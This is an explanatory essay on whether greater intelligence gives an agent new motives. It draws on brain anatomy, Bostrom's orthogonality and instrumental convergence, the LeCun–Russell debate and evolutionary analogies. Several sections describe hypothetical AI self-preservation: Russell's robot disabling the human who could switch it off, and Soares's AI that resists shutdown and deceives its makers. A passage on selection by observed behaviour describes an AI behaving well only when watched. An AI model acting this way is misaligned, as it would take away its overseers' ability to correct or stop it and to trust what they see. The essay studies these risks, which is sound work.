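# Comparing brains and AI: does greater intelligence change what an agent wants?

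## What the comparisons claim and the terms they use

People forecasting what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will pursue often reason from animals and humans, because brains are the best-studied systems that both learn about the world and want things in it. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the machine-learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that the brainstem "has a directive", for example to mate with somebody successful. The much cleverer cortex, he said, works out what success means in a modern society and carries the directive out. Patel wondered whether this is an example of "alignment success". Alignment is the field's word for getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend.

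If he is right, a controller can be less clever than the thing it controls. People, or a fairly simple program that scores an AI's work, might keep a far more capable system working toward an aim they could not spell out in detail. The comparison is not reassuring if he is wrong about the brain, or if he is right for reasons that do not apply to machines.

### Three questions about capacity and motive

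Arguments of this sort tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether greater cognitive capacity creates new final motives. Cognitive capacity means how well an agent can model its world, learn and plan, whatever it is trying to achieve. A final motive is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. A boy might learn chess to please his father, get very good at it, and forty years later play through old games alone in the evenings. An onlooker would find it hard to tell whether the skill created a new love of chess or whether older satisfactions, such as praise and the pleasure of mastering something, became attached to the game.

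Another question is whether capacity changes how an agent pursues the motives it already has. In everyday life it clearly does. A hungry toddler cries, while a hungry adult finds the fridge empty and orders a week's groceries. The hunger is much the same, but the adult plans much further ahead, and someone who saw only the shopping list might not guess that hunger prompted it.

Another question is whether a simpler system can keep directing a more capable one. A newborn can get two adults out of bed night after night without knowing how they warm the milk. The crying works because the adults already care about the baby. They wouldn't respond the same way to a neighbour's car alarm, even though it is louder.

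Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might think that capacity never creates a motive and still doubt that a simple system can steer a clever one, since an agent with unchanged motives may satisfy them in ways the simple system did not foresee. Hunger itself has not changed, but Sutskever told Patel that it guides people badly now that food is abundant.

### Motives, rewards and fitness

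A motive is whatever makes an outcome attractive or aversive to an agent, as distinct from the agent's skill in reaching or avoiding it. An innate drive, such as hunger or pain, is a motive that rests on circuitry specified by the genome. A learned goal is an aim that forms within a lifetime, out of experience and innate drives. For example, the wish to get out of debt takes years of acquaintance with money to form, and it probably gets much of its force from older motives like fear and shame.

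A motive is innate or learned depending on where it came from, and final or instrumental depending on its role. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Much of the dispute concerns goals that are learned but final, as the chess player's may be.

A reward signal rates how good an outcome was, and so shapes what a learning system learns to do. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI models with such signals, a model attempts a problem, perhaps over thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. In the simplest version, Sutskever explained to Patel, that score is the training signal for every step. A value function estimates partway through whether things are going well, so a chess player who loses a piece can learn from the blunder without finishing the game. Patel was unsure whether the brainstem's directive is more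 like a reward signal or a value function.

A reward signal changes the learner, but it is not a motive. The trained learner may be attracted to what its designers meant to reward, or to something that only occurred alongside it during training.

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how far an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favours genes that raise it, but an animal can have high fitness while caring only about food, warmth and its young.

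### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave two claims about intelligence and motive their usual names. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where you can't infer a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes from its position on the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so wanting only to count grains of sand doesn't make an agent unintelligent. A philosopher might call such an agent irrational, or blind to moral facts. Bostrom replies that an agent could lack whatever faculty this richer sense of rationality requires and still be very good at getting what it wants.

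He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, add that a system's goals constrain its skills, since one that sorts family photographs needs computer vision but has little use for computer algebra. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends the narrower thesis that if people can build AIs with human-level intelligence, they can build them with a very wide range of goals.

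These claims are about what is possible, not about which goals a particular training method tends to produce. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Evidence from biology bears mainly on tendencies. If every lineage of animals that evolved larger brains also acquired new final motives, that would not refute orthogonality as Bostrom states it, but the thesis would be a poor guide to what developers should expect from the systems they train.

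The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, because some means help with almost any goal. Survival is the standard example. Most goals concern the future, and an agent that still exists then can work towards them. An agent also has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it keeps wanting it. Humans seem to value survival partly for its own sake, but an AI might protect itself even if it placed no such value on survival. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice reasons like these.

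The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower may or may not resist. He points out that filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among people in modern societies, but nobody would call it a drive.

This makes it hard to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour. An AI that resists shutdown may have acquired a new final motive, or it may have inferred that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. One way to tell which is to change the task so that staying on no longer helps, and see whether the resistance stops.

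### The parts of the brain

Comparisons with AI usually divide the brain into a part that thinks and a part that wants. The thinking part is the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which the Merck Manuals describe as 2 to 4 millimetres thick. According to Radiopaedia's *Cerebral cortex*, about 90% of the human cortex is neocortex, which has six layers; the rest, including the hippocampus, has three. In these debates, "cortex" nearly always means neocortex, which is usually described as the place where a mammal learns a model of its world. *Know Your Brain* (2025), a guide from the US neurology institute NINDS, attributes conscious thought, memory, planning and imagination to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that the cortex covers.

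The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells beneath the cortex, around the thalamus, a relay station near the brain's centre. NINDS's *Brain Basics* describes them as initiating and integrating movement, and Parkinson's disease affects them. The hypothalamus, a small region just under the thalamus, links the nervous system to the hormones. Explanations of hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour usually start with it. The brainstem, lower still, joins the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing and heartbeat going. The midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, controls some reflexes and is involved in eye movements.

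The limbic system is a group of structures around the inner border of the cortex that textbooks connect with emotion and memory. It commonly includes the cingulate gyrus, hippocampus, amygdala and hypothalamus, but *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease* reports that researchers still don't agree on which structures belong to it. *The limbic system* (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007) traces the term to 1952 and Paul MacLean, who also proposed the "triune brain" of three evolutionary layers. The paper treats the limbic system as a functional concept that lacks empirical proof.

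"Older brain structures" commonly refers to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and sometimes the limbic system. Macmillan's *Older Brain Structures*, a psychology textbook chapter, contrasts them with the "newer brain regions" used for thinking and talking. The label is a convention and doesn't match how the brain develops in the embryo. CUNY's *The Brain and Nervous System* explains that the cortex and the hypothalamus both develop from the forebrain, while the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, forms from a separate swelling.

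Sarma and Hay base a proposal for AI safety on this division. They use a list, from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, of seven motivational and emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Most of these involve the hypothalamus, the amygdala or a midbrain region called the periaqueductal grey. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI might start with goals modelled on the seven systems and refine them by observing people. The list doesn't fit the division exactly, since the panic system includes the anterior cingulate, which is part of the cortex.

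### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Most of these arguments share a form: brains and AI systems are alike in certain respects, and brains have some further feature, so AI systems will probably have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews how philosophers judge such arguments. Counting similarities is a bad method. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes from this that lines of equal length do too.

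The swan example lacks a connection between the likeness and the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse required this connection to be causal. In the familiar case, the shared properties must be causally related to the feature, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this somewhat too strict. Mathematicians argue by analogy without appealing to causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, without knowing how any of the twelve related to that attraction. But he then called for an experiment to test the prediction. Nobody can yet run such a test on future AI systems, and a claim about what training will make a system want is a claim about causes. It is therefore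 fair to require, as Hesse did, that the mechanism that produced the feature in brains should also be at work in the AI.

The philosopher Paul Bartha holds that a good argument by analogy needs a clear connection in the familiar case and no critical difference that would break that connection in the new one. Applied to comparisons between brains and AI, this standard gives three tests.

- What corresponds to what? The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, so somebody has to name the elements. Patel's brainstem might stand for human supervisors, for the program that scores an AI's answers, or for a small AI that monitors a larger one, and each choice yields a different lesson. There may also be more to match than a single score. Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*, interviewed a researcher who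 thinks evolution may have built many training targets into the brain, for different areas and different stages of development.
- Do both cases share the mechanism? In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that meperidine, a compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl as morphine does. He guessed that it might also kill pain, and trials in animals and then people bore him out. The likeness he relied on was one that could plausibly cause the effect.
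- Which known difference would reverse the conclusion? Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. In the brain's case, suppose that people go on heeding hunger because the cortex cannot switch the hypothalamus off. An AI that could edit its own reward signal would then be a reason to expect the opposite outcome.

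An analogy between brains and AI may be useful to an engineer even if it predicts poorly what AI will be like. Sarma and Hay distinguish anthropomorphic bias, which is assuming that any AI will resemble people, from anthropomorphic design, which is deliberately building one that does. A designer can copy a human mechanism that ordinary training would never produce, though the copy still has to work.

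### Four positions

People who make these comparisons have drawn four main conclusions.

- Intelligence brings no motives of its own: the neocortex learns and plans in the service of drives that other structures supply, so a machine that reproduced only the learning would want nothing beyond what its makers put in.
- Evolution failed to pass its goal on to humans: natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness and produced people who care about other things, so training an AI towards a target is no guarantee that the AI will care about the target.
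- The brain shows a simpler system directing a cleverer one: old and fairly crude structures still set the aims that a sophisticated cortex pursues, so people may be able to do the same with an AI that outthinks them.
- Everything depends on how the steering signals are designed: rewards and other innate signals shape what a learning brain comes to want, so an AI's motives will turn on which signals its developers choose and how well those signals work.

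## The view that intelligence brings no motives of its own

Jeff Hawkins has used neuroscience to argue in detail that a machine could be highly intelligent and want nothing. He designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and in 2005 founded the company Numenta to work out how the neocortex works. In *A Thousand Brains*, he treats the cortex as an organ for learning about the world and attributes human drives to the rest of the brain.

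### Hawkins's argument

Hawkins starts from the uniformity of the cortex. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that regions with different jobs, such as seeing and touching, have very similar circuitry. He suggested that the human cortex grew large by repeating one basic unit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins said there are about 150,000 of these units, or columns, and compared them to grains of rice packed side by side. In blind people, cortex that would otherwise handle vision often processes touch or hearing instead. In The Jim Rutt Show episode *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins cited this as evidence that every column runs the same general learning procedure.

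A column learns through movement. As a fingertip moves around a coffee cup, the column that receives its signals also tracks the fingertip's location, and so builds a model of the cup's shape. Thousands of columns do this at once and settle on what the object is by something like a vote. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn such models. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar water bottle expects the cap to turn and come off, and if it turns the wrong way, the surprise corrects the model. The same model lets a person plan by imagining what different actions would lead to.

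According to Hawkins, nothing in this process makes one outcome preferable to another. He compares the cortex's model to a map, which has no motives of its own and can be used by an ambulance driver or a burglar.

Preferences come from older brain structures. In Hawkins's illustration, those structures signal hunger, and the cortex finds in its model two places where food turned up before. The route to one follows a river, and the route to the other crosses a field where tigers live. To the cortex, the tigers are just another fact about the field. The older structures associate tigers with danger and respond to the thought of that route with cortisol and other chemicals that steer the cortex away from it.

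If greed and fear come from those structures, a machine that copies only the cortex should have neither. Hawkins still thinks machines will need some motives, since construction robots sent to Mars, for example, might otherwise sit idle. He expects that designers will have to build these motives in deliberately and will also add safeguards, much as carmakers fit automatic emergency braking. He argues that a machine pursuing the wrong goal would become dangerous only if it ignored every instruction after the first and had enough resources to defeat all human efforts to stop it, and he finds both conditions improbable.

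### Evolution as the source of drives

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, draws a similar conclusion from evolution. They describe intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, that does not itself create a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms survival instincts. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

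Zador and LeCun support this view with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally, over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

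The elephants are the better evidence, because males and females presumably differ little in intelligence but a good deal in how much they fight. So an intelligent animal need not want high rank. The comparison is much less useful on survival, the other drive that Zador and LeCun want to separate from intelligence, because elephants and orangutans of both sexes avoid danger. All these animals also evolved, so comparing them can't show what an intelligence with a different origin would want.

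The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more sweeping argument about motives in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and calls the goals "extraneous to the intelligence". He argues that people imagine power-hungry robots because, in humans, reasoning happens to come with a desire to beat rivals. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him calling this the projection of "a parochial alpha-male psychology". In his view, a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, blobs that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

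Pinker also dismisses the fear that an AI might follow an instruction so literally that it causes a disaster. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine wouldn't make such blunders. But this is hard to reconcile with his first point. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand what its owner meant and still have no motive to do it.

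John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, is more guarded in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He described animals like us as motivated intelligences that can act. The AIs of his day had at most trivial motives, unconnected to any broad picture of the world, and could do only a few things, such as run a refinery. He likened them to Buddhas, who contemplate without desire. But he thought that people could turn such systems into motivated agents, and that it would be insane to do so, so his reassurance holds only as long as developers choose not to.

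All these writers accept something close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom himself is worried, because under the thesis a superintelligence could be a shmoo or a counter of sand grains, and the thesis doesn't help predict which of them a given project will build.

### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, several AI researchers replied, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, raised the standard objection that an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has reason to resist shutdown and gain power, because both would help it make money.

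The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a smaller example using a Markov decision process. In this mathematical model, an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

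Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that he had given the robot only the desire to fetch the coffee, with no hatred or survival instinct.

Zador doubted that pressing the button would be the best choice in any realistic setting. People might retaliate, or might build robots whose only job was to protect humans from other robots. If *r* is the chance that pressing the button gets the robot stopped anyway, pressing yields 1 − *r*, so the robot does better to leave the human alone whenever *r* is larger than *p*. Zador compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural solution.

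LeCun had a different remedy, which was to build in safeguards. He wrote that only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without them, and he compared doing so to building cars without brakes. In the toy model, a safeguard is easy to write. If switching off a human carries a penalty of 1 or more, the agent never gains by pressing the button.

But someone has to think of each penalty in advance. Zador himself mentioned that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field round its off switch. That would hurt nobody, so a penalty for harming people wouldn't discourage it. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

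LeCun also pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He is right about errands, but his point doesn't apply to an ongoing task like Olds's stock trading, which has no end point.

Russell's example refutes the claim that self-protection requires a survival instinct, but it doesn't show how often a real system would protect itself. That depends on quantities like *p* and *r*, and on what else the system values. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained on his site TurnTrout that nobody in the debate had noticed this. He wrote that they should have argued about how likely it is, for a given range of objectives, that seeking power is the best strategy or that a system learns to seek it. A later section describes experiments on present-day AI systems that bear on whether systems learn to seek power.

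LeCun's last argument was that the AI of 2019 didn't pursue objectives at all. He said training optimised a system in advance, and the system then carried out its task without regard to the objective. This describes a program that labels photographs quite well, but it is less convincing for the reinforcement learning that Sutskever described to Patel. A model trained this way may or may not end up with a high score as its goal, but its training rewards it for finding ways round obstacles.

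### LeCun's built-in objectives

In the same exchange, LeCun argued that engineers will find it easier to shape a machine's objectives than parents and lawmakers find it to shape people's. Evolution hardwired certain objectives into humans, and parents and lawmakers can only work around those with approval and punishment, while engineers can edit a machine's intrinsic objective directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave, much as people bring up children, without rewriting its code.

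These built-in objectives would play the role that instincts play in animals. LeCun expected them to outweigh subgoals, which he thought were much weaker motives because they are adopted only as a means to something else. If subgoals were strong motives, he asked, why do non-social animals such as orangutans show no urge to dominate others? A simpler explanation is that an animal that lives alone and feeds itself has little to gain from dominating others, so its indifference to rank doesn't tell us how hard it would work for something it did need.

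Zador and LeCun argued in their article that machines would lack dangerous drives because nothing had put them there. The proposal instead makes safety depend on engineers building in the right drives. Russell saw no hope of working out the correct objective beforehand and installing it. He proposed that machines should treat the objective as uncertain and leave alone those parts of the world whose value to people they don't know.

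Yoshua Bengio, also a pioneer of deep learning, asked what would happen if an AI became clever enough to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set that objective. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces outputs such as images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. This did not reassure Bengio, who said that learned discriminators tend to be biased and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator tends to end up producing only one kind of output.

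LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as a sign that people correct objectives when bad effects appear, while Russell took it as proof that capable people install the wrong objective in a powerful system. Both readings are fair, and both imply that objectives will need correcting, but it matters more whether people will still be able to correct them when the need becomes clear. Facebook's ranking software had no means of resisting a change, whereas an agent that understands its situation might have the means and, as Bostrom argued, a reason. The same possibility weakens Hawkins's confident claim that a machine would have no reason to obey one instruction and ignore the next.

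Bengio suspected that much of the disagreement was about acceptable risk. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not when the stakes were existential.

### What people attach to the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares most of Hawkins's picture of the brain but rejects his conclusion. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which sends the learning subsystem rewards and other signals. He agrees that a cortex alone might be as harmless as a map on a table. But he writes that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". He argues that a useful machine will also have a part that does the steering subsystem's job, and that the machine's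 safety will depend on how people design that part.

Hawkins's own projects support this point. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a platform for building AI and robotics applications based on the brain's principles. His colleague Viviane Clay said on The Jim Rutt Show that its learning modules, which imitate cortical columns, can connect to cameras and touch sensors, and to actuators, which let a machine act. Hawkins added that every column in the cortex, as far as anyone knows, has a motor output.

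Being able to move doesn't give a system a motive, but if learning requires movement, as Hawkins believes, something has to decide which movement comes next. A robot finger exploring a cup could follow the rim, move down the handle, or leave the cup and press a button on the wall. A rule that favours whichever movement will teach the system most is already a simple kind of curiosity. Byrnes suspects that a general learner needs an innate drive of this sort early in training, though it could perhaps do without one later, once it had learned that gathering information is useful. So even a machine built purely to learn about the world may need at least one preference.

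Hawkins could reply that the machine he proposed would have motives, but only ones that people chose. His Mars robots have a job to do, and he wants safeguards. This reply is fair but incomplete, because he compares the safeguards to his car's braking system, and a car has no plans that braking would disrupt. A robot with a goal, like Russell's, might treat a safeguard as an obstacle.

Byrnes also says Hawkins contradicts himself. In chapter 10 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins writes that the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values. In chapter 16, he identifies "we" with the cortex's model of ourselves, and laments that this intelligent "we" is stuck in a body largely controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". He says we can imagine a better future, but the old brain could ruin everything. Byrnes objects that if "we" are a model without goals, we can't be hoping for a better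 future or trying to outwit the brainstem.

Byrnes thinks Hawkins's mistake is to sort motives by whether he approves of them. On this reading, Hawkins assigns the wish to understand the universe to the cortex because it feels like part of oneself, and hunger and lust to the old brain because they feel like intrusions. Byrnes holds that all motives, including the admirable ones, come ultimately from the steering subsystem.

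Hawkins could respond in two ways. He could accept that the cortex produces some aims of its own, but then a machine that copies the cortex might do so too. Or he could say that the wish for a better future is a learned goal, built up from innate motives such as curiosity or affection for one's children. The cortex would then still start without motives, but a learning system might form goals from its initial drives that conflict with some of them, as a dieter's goal conflicts with hunger. Even designers who chose a machine's starting drives carefully would therefore have to consider what goals it might form from them.

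### Wolves, dogs and markets

Zador and LeCun's argument assumes that selection doesn't act on AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in "Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans". *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) sets out Hendrycks's case before arguing against it. The biologist Richard Lewontin defined natural selection as occurring wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. AI models differ from one another, form lineages, as from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and succeed or fail in the market. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be deceptive, hungry for power and weakly bound by morals.

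The philosopher Maarten Boudry wrote a reply with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who has published on AI safety. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders have selected them for friendliness over many generations, and a dog that attacks people usually doesn't get to breed. Even fierce breeds are fierce because people wanted them to be. Boudry's test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly pass because most choose their own mates. AI passes because humans decide which models to develop and release.

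Boudry argues that developers and customers mostly select for helpfulness. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company hurries to fix it. Fierce competition between firms needn't make their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety more than anything else. Rival states might want weapons that kill on command, but none wants them to attack their own maker.

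Boudry acknowledges that domestication can be shallow: after thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still struggle at slaughter. His ideal is an animal from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which comes to the table and recommends cuts of its own body. Pinker's shmoos also want to be eaten. An AI has no wild ancestors, so its developers may have fewer inherited drives to remove.

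The breeding comparison has a weakness, because human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", as Darwin observed in a passage Boudry quotes. Plane crashes and rude chatbots are easy to see, but an AI that behaved well whenever its developers were watching would pass their selection whatever it did at other times. If hiding a fault is easier than fixing it, selection based on observed behaviour could favour hiding it, even though nobody wants that. So domestication gives a good reason to doubt Hendrycks's broad prediction, but only for traits that the breeder can detect.

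The argument also depends on people staying in control of selection, as breeders do. Boudry came to accept part of Hendrycks's view. He thinks superintelligent AIs might well evolve a lust for dominance if people ever let them compete freely, with the most ruthless surviving to reproduce. Friederich, who was more worried at first, now worries less about evolution but still worries about other routes to disaster. Their disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore largely about how much control companies and governments will give up under pressure from rivals, which biology can't settle.

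### Where an AI could get its motives

The part of the view that holds up is the claim that a motive needs a source. Russell's robot is consistent with this, since its interest in staying switched on comes entirely from the reward for coffee. Byrnes, Hawkins's sharpest critic here, holds a stricter version of the claim than Hawkins does. Anyone who predicts that a future AI will want power should therefore be able to say what, other than its intelligence, would make it want power.

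The reassuring conclusion follows only if dangerous motives must come from a source that AI lacks. Zador and LeCun show that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean they will have none. An engineer can give a system a motive on purpose, as Hawkins expects for his Mars robots, and that motive can make survival useful even if the engineer never thought about survival.

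Language models have another possible source of motives, which the 2019 argument left out. Although the models didn't evolve, in pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people who had evolved to want to live and often to win. Whether a model takes on such motives or merely learns to describe them depends on its training and can't be determined from the anatomy of the cortex.

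## The view that evolution failed to pass its goal on to humans

If a motive needs a source, people building AI will want to know how closely the motive matches what produced it. Humans are the usual cautionary example, because few people care how widely their own genes spread, even though evolution selected for it.

### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, and those genes became common.
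2. Early animals couldn't think about fitness. Selection instead produced brains that pursue stand-ins for it, such as sweetness and sex, which at the time usually led to survival and offspring.
3. While conditions stayed much the same, an animal that pursued the stand-ins also tended to reproduce, so it behaved rather as if it wanted to spread its genes.
4. Humans became capable enough to remake their surroundings, and they found ways to get the stand-ins without reproducing. They also worked out what genetic fitness is, but hardly anyone adopted it as a goal.
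5. A process that selects strongly for one thing can therefore produce an agent that wants another, so training an AI on a target need not make it want that target.

The words "need not" in the last step matter because one example can show that a mismatch is possible, but not how often mismatches happen or how large they tend to be. Some of the argument's best-known supporters go further and expect a large mismatch by default.

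### What a sweetener changes

Artificial sweeteners are a small example of a stand-in no longer serving evolution's goal, because they taste sweet but provide little or no energy. The anthropology magazine Sapiens explains that the tongue only detects a taste, and the brain determines the response. If the same response helps over many generations, natural selection turns it into an instinct. Newborns reject bitter things, which may be toxic, and are drawn to sugar without being taught to do either.

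Suppose a forager always picks the sweetest food within reach. When she can choose among leaves, unripe figs and ripe figs, she takes the ripe figs, which are also her best source of energy. If we add a spoonful of sucralose, the sweetener in many diet drinks, she takes that instead, though it gives her almost no energy. Only her options have changed, since she likes sweetness as much as before and chooses in the same way.

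Sucralose exists because people learned chemistry and built factories. A forager could not have made it, however much she liked sweet food. The modern shopper's reasons are also more complicated than hers. He may buy a diet drink to lose weight, a learned goal that probably draws on older motives such as wanting to look attractive. The sweetener lets him pursue that goal without giving up the sweet taste.

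Sweeteners separate taste from calories, but they don't clearly reduce fitness, since a person surrounded by cheap sugar may be healthier without the calories. Contraception is the stronger example because it separates sex from conception. A couple who understand how conception works can have sex for forty years and raise two children or none, with their desire for sex unchanged.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in two older essays. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, he describes how taste buds adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit now operate in a world of cheap chocolate. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines agents who care only about genetic fitness. Unlike people, they would have no interest in sex with birth control, and they would stop eating candy as soon as it harmed their chances of surviving or reproducing.

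A commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) says this part of the argument is not controversial among scientists who study the evolution of behaviour. Before the 1980s, according to the commenter, researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness, but few thought animals literally made decisions that way. In the late 1980s John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explicitly replaced this model with the idea of many separate adaptations, each tracking something that used to go along with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

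### From an analogy to a forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) puts the argument in machine learning terms. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for neural network settings that do well on a task. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, one that searches through possible plans using its own objective. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. In the comparison with biology, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer.

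Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. During training, all the doors happen to be red. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things earn exactly the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the agent's goal match the reward, which they distinguish from the problem of choosing the right reward.

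They call a person's decision not to have children only "a possible example" of behaviour that does badly by evolution's standard. In a footnote, they describe the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and to some extent an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the comparison further in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far from anything in its training, and that its good behaviour will not carry over with its skills. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and finds that the training works well. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply. It keeps everything it learned about thinking accurately,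 but begins to resist shutdown and to deceive its makers when that is useful.

Soares thinks skills and goals develop differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason, whereas nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers prefer. His central analogy is human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry, since they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. When humans became able to reason about it, they didn't start eating for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about reproduction.

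The human case supports that last observation. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI's training in accepting shutdown would collapse, because that depends on how far AI training works like evolution. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. A later section covers that dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which emphasises how hard motives are to predict. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as claiming that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. It would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. In *Book Review*,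 the blogger Scott Alexander describes the book's imaginary chatbot, Mink, which its makers train to keep users chatting. Mink might come to prefer artificial chat partners to people, or odd strings of text that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation. It might even prefer angry users to happy ones.

How surprising ice cream is depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone told only that selection favours genes that spread would have little hope of predicting it, but someone who also had a list of human tastes, including sugar and fat, could guess that a rich society would sell a lot of sweet, fatty food. The book's examples therefore show that a selection criterion is a poor guide to motives, but not that motives would be equally hard to predict for someone who could find out the agent's drives.

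### Was fitness ever a target?

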